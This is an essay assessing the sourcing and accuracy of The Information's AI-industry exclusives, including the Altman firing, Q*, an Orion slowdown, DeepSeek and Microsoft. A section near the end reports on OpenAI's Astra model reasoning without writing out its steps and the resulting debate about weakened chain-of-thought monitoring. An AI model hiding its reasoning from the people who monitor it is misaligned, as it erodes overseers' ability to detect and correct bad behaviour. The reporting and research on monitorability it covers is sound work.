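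Reporters sometimes miss public clues at first. Efrati described one in a November 2024 edition of AI Agenda titled *Goodbye, GPT. Hello, Reasoning 'O'*. On Halloween, a Reddit user had asked Sam Altman whether GPT-5 was coming. Altman replied that OpenAI was prioritizing o1, its new reasoning model, and o1's successors, and that computing power was short. "We didn't think much of it at the time," Efrati wrote. The answer made sense to him only after he and two colleagues had reported on trouble with OpenAI's next GPT model.

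Newsrooms differ in how much checking they require for a tip. *A quick lesson on anonymous source usage* (Sullivan, 2017) describes the Houston Chronicle's rules. A senior editor must know who the source is, two sources must normally have the same first-hand knowledge, and one of a few top editors must sign off before publication. The Chronicle makes an exception for what its executive editor called a "golden source", such as a police chief discussing an investigation. The Information does not appear to publish an equivalent rule. It sometimes relies on one person, as Drew did for the story on Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. His source had "direct knowledge", which could describe an executive who approved the deal or a junior employee who saw the paperwork.

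Reporters also normally ask the company for comment, and the conversation may be on or off the record. Lessin debated this with Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, in *Jawbone, Off the Record*, an old episode of the outlet's podcast introduced by Dotan. A company can use the request to correct a mistake or to steer the story without being named.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

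Willison's *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* shows how much a reader can learn from the attributions alone. His example is an article about Altman's dismissal that relied almost entirely on unnamed sources. He points out that an editor, as well as the reporter, probably knows who they are.

A company finds a story hardest to deny when the reporter has seen a document that supports it. The Information advertises such documents when it has them, as in the headline *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. But a document's existence doesn't prove that its contents are true or complete. A revenue forecast in a leaked presentation is still a forecast, and the person who leaked it chose which pages to send. It also matters whether the reporter read the document or heard about it from someone who had.

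Several unnamed sources are better than one if they learned the facts separately. Three engineers who heard the same manager speak at a meeting can confirm what the manager said, but their agreement adds little evidence that it was true. "People familiar with the matter" can describe sources of either kind. When there is only one source, the report's reliability depends almost entirely on that person's job, which the attribution often leaves out.

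### Altman's dismissal and a reported breakthrough

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he was back as chief executive within a week. The Information's coverage of the episode won the small-newsroom prize for breaking news from SABEW, the business journalists' society. In SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Honorees*, the judges called the stories "well-sourced" and praised their real-time context. Lessin's note to staff, published by The Information, lists eight winners, few of whom covered OpenAI full time: Woo, Gardizy, Holmes, Efrati, Victor, Palazzolo, Weinberg and Kate Clark.

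SABEW received 1,103 entries from 181 organisations that year, and only The New York Times won more categories than The Information's five. But The Information won the breaking-news prize against other small newsrooms, while The Wall Street Journal competed in a different division. The judges' two lines of comment also don't mention any check on the unnamed sources. The award is good evidence that other journalists respected the work, but weaker evidence that each detail was right.

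On November 28, The Information reported that OpenAI did not plan to give Microsoft or other investors board seats, and that Altman was not expected to join the new board. A day later, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. The report was right about board seats but did not include the observer role. Altman stayed off the board at first, but rejoined it in March 2024.

The more contentious story came on November 22. Victor and Efrati reported that OpenAI had made a technical advance earlier in the year, and that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had used it to build Q*, a model that could solve maths problems it had not seen before. The story's opening relied on one person familiar with the matter, who said the advance had worried some staff. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week later, he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak", which came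 close to confirming the report because "leak" implies that the information was real.

Better evidence came almost three years later from one of the two researchers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up reasoning models came in mid-2023, from a project called "RLSlow". He recalls spending that night at the office with "Szymon", thinking about machines smarter than people. He doesn't mention Q* in that passage, so connecting the two is an inference, but the people and the year match. The single source seems to have been right that something important had happened.

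The headline, *OpenAI Made an AI Breakthrough Before Altman Firing, Stoking Excitement and Concern*, placed the breakthrough before the firing without claiming that one caused the other, but many readers inferred that it did. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board and ruled out concern about product safety or the pace of development as a cause. OpenAI had an interest in that finding and released only the summary, but it is still more direct evidence about the board's reasons than the order of events in a headline.

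### The slowdown in "GPT" improvements

Until 2024, AI labs improved their language models mainly by pretraining them on more text with more computing power. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. On November 9, 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati published a story about the returns from this method, headlined *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*. The reporters were a little more careful in the first paragraph, writing that the rate of improvement "appears to be slowing down". In the second, they said OpenAI was already developing other techniques to make up for it.

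Several unnamed people, including OpenAI employees, gave fairly specific evidence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the next model, codenamed Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Orion was better at language but not consistently better at programming, and it might cost more to run. OpenAI was short of good training text and had set up a team under Nick Ryder in response. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, employees said that training on text produced by other models made Orion too much like its predecessors.

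Altman publicly answered "There is no wall," though the reporters had not written that there was one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he saw no sign of levelling off but admitted that it could happen at any time. The most useful reply came from an OpenAI employee, who wrote in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute that there were now two dimensions of scaling, one during training and one while the model works on an answer, and that the older one was "absolutely still a thing". He and the reporters could both be right, because a method can still work while each further improvement takes more resources.

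Other writers were the ones who described the slowdown as a wall. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI's next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck*, is much stronger than the original, and The Decoder wrote that the slowdown affected the entire AI industry. In *The AI Wall*, Siegler credited The Information with reporting the slowdown first, then discussed a later story that found similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, which gave the industry-wide claim some support. But he also wrote that breakthroughs were slowing "fast", though he guessed in his subtitle that it was probably a temporary plateau.

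Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* muddles the credit by placing a Reuters story before The Information's, although Reuters published two days later. The similar accounts from Reuters and Bloomberg are useful support for The Information's story, provided their reporters weren't talking to the same few people.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Altman had announced it as the company's last model without a chain of thought, the written-out steps that a reasoning model produces before it answers. The warning about cost held up very well, since OpenAI charged developers thirty times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's. Efrati's follow-up held up less well. He wrote that OpenAI "may" start naming models like Orion as part of the "o" family, though the headline presented the end of the GPT name as certain. OpenAI instead built reasoning into GPT-5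 and kept the GPT name.

The 2024 story about a slowdown would have been badly wrong as a forecast about AI in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model it released in September 2026, gives scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar games. OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. So the story correctly described a problem with pretraining at the time, and labs got around it by adding reinforcement learning while continuing to use pretraining.

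### Who was first to DeepSeek?

Lessin's claim about DeepSeek is a different kind of evidence because she made it under her own name about her own staff. In the September 2026 podcast interview that Roush summarised, she said her reporters in China "were the first to report about DeepSeek", but the quoted remark includes no date, headline or competitor. Confirmation from DeepSeek wouldn't settle the claim, because it depends on when other newsrooms first reported on the company.

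Lessin's claim that her reporters were first to cover DeepSeek is almost certainly wrong if taken literally. The Chinese business outlet 36Kr interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about his plans for large language models in May 2023, before DeepSeek existed as a company, and again in July 2024. Lessin may have meant that her reporters were first in English, or first to see that DeepSeek threatened American labs. Either would be a real achievement, but each claim needs a dated article to support it. DeepSeek also published its models and technical papers openly, so early coverage depended partly on noticing public material.

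The outlet's later work on the company involved much more secrecy. A December 2025 exclusive, *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, described a smuggling operation. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such a scheme and called it far-fetched. Nvidia would know a good deal about where its chips go, but it also had strong commercial reasons not to find out that they were going to China, so its reply did not settle whether the central claim was true.

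### Astra and the reasoning that nobody can read

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to the free summary, a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make it and similar models reveal less of their "thinking". Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, so they have less to read if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. The Information discussed the story on TITV on September 2, 2026.

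Neither the headline nor the summary identifies who was concerned, so non-subscribers can't tell whether the alarm came from inside OpenAI. The critics who spoke publicly were outsiders. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other labs copying the design and taking it further. The web address of The Information's article contains the words "secret technique", which are missing from the headline. An editor may have toned down the headline, or the address may come from a draft.

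OpenAI objected strongly. Pachocki, by then its chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted that he did not deny the company had used the design. He and his colleagues came closer to confirming it when they complained to Kahn's readers and others that The Information had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the design's use so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed the story. The company told her that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

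That leaves the cause in dispute. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* takes a middle position, arguing that some people had read too much into the design but that OpenAI's own safety documentation confirmed that monitoring worked substantially less well on Astra than on the previous model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report exactly this kind of change. The public argument continued after the release, when Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Astra could solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head".

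In November, Pachocki and his colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that some design changes help models reason without writing out their steps, and that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable. These findings make the link The Information's reporters drew more plausible than OpenAI's first response suggested, but they don't establish how much of the change in Astra came from the design.

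### Denials, and stories that can't fail

In December 2025, The Information reported that some Microsoft divisions had lowered their growth targets for certain AI products after salespeople missed them. Microsoft told CNBC that The Information had confused growth targets with sales quotas, that it had not cut its total quotas for AI products, and that it had told the outlet so before publication. Both accounts could be true, because a company can lower a target in one division without changing the total. Investors sold Microsoft shares on the news, and few of them are likely to have considered this distinction.

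Successes are easier to find than failures, because an outlet has good reason to remind readers of a scoop that came true and none to mention a reported product that never appeared. Stories about plans are also very hard to prove wrong. If OpenAI never buys Trail of Bits, the report of early talks may still have been accurate. A fair test would be to collect every exclusive from a given period, set aside those about talks and intentions, and check the rest against later filings, releases and court records. The four cases here were prominent, so they can't show how often the desk's exclusives hold up overall.

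### The argument over unnamed sources

Henry Blodget defended unnamed sources in business reporting when he explained Business Insider's policy of granting anonymity to anyone at any time. He argued, in Poynter's summary, that almost no one in business except the people who write press releases is allowed to talk to reporters, so a journalist who wants to know what led to a press release has to protect the people who were there. Blodget also admitted that some anonymous sources lie, exaggerate and plant information because they will never have to defend it in public.

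AI labs fit his description well. Their employees know about unreleased products and safety problems that outsiders can't observe, and the labs tend to give their official account late. Pachocki promised more detail on Astra's design only after The Information wrote about it. Without the leak, people would still have learned at the release that Astra was harder to monitor, but they might have waited much longer to hear about its design.

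The sources' motives are still a problem. An employee who warns about a model may be frightened by it, or may have lost an internal argument over it. An investor who passes on revenue figures may want to sell shares. A motive doesn't make information false, but it affects what the source leaves out, and readers can't allow for that if they know only that the information came from "people familiar with the matter". The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* advises readers not to dismiss such reporting out of hand, and to check whether the outlet explains why the source isn't named and has a published policy on unnamed sources.

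The Information could often give more of that explanation, such as whether a source worked for the buyer or the seller, and whether they had read a document or only heard about it. But if only a dozen people worked on a feature of a model, describing the source as an engineer on the project could let the company identify them.
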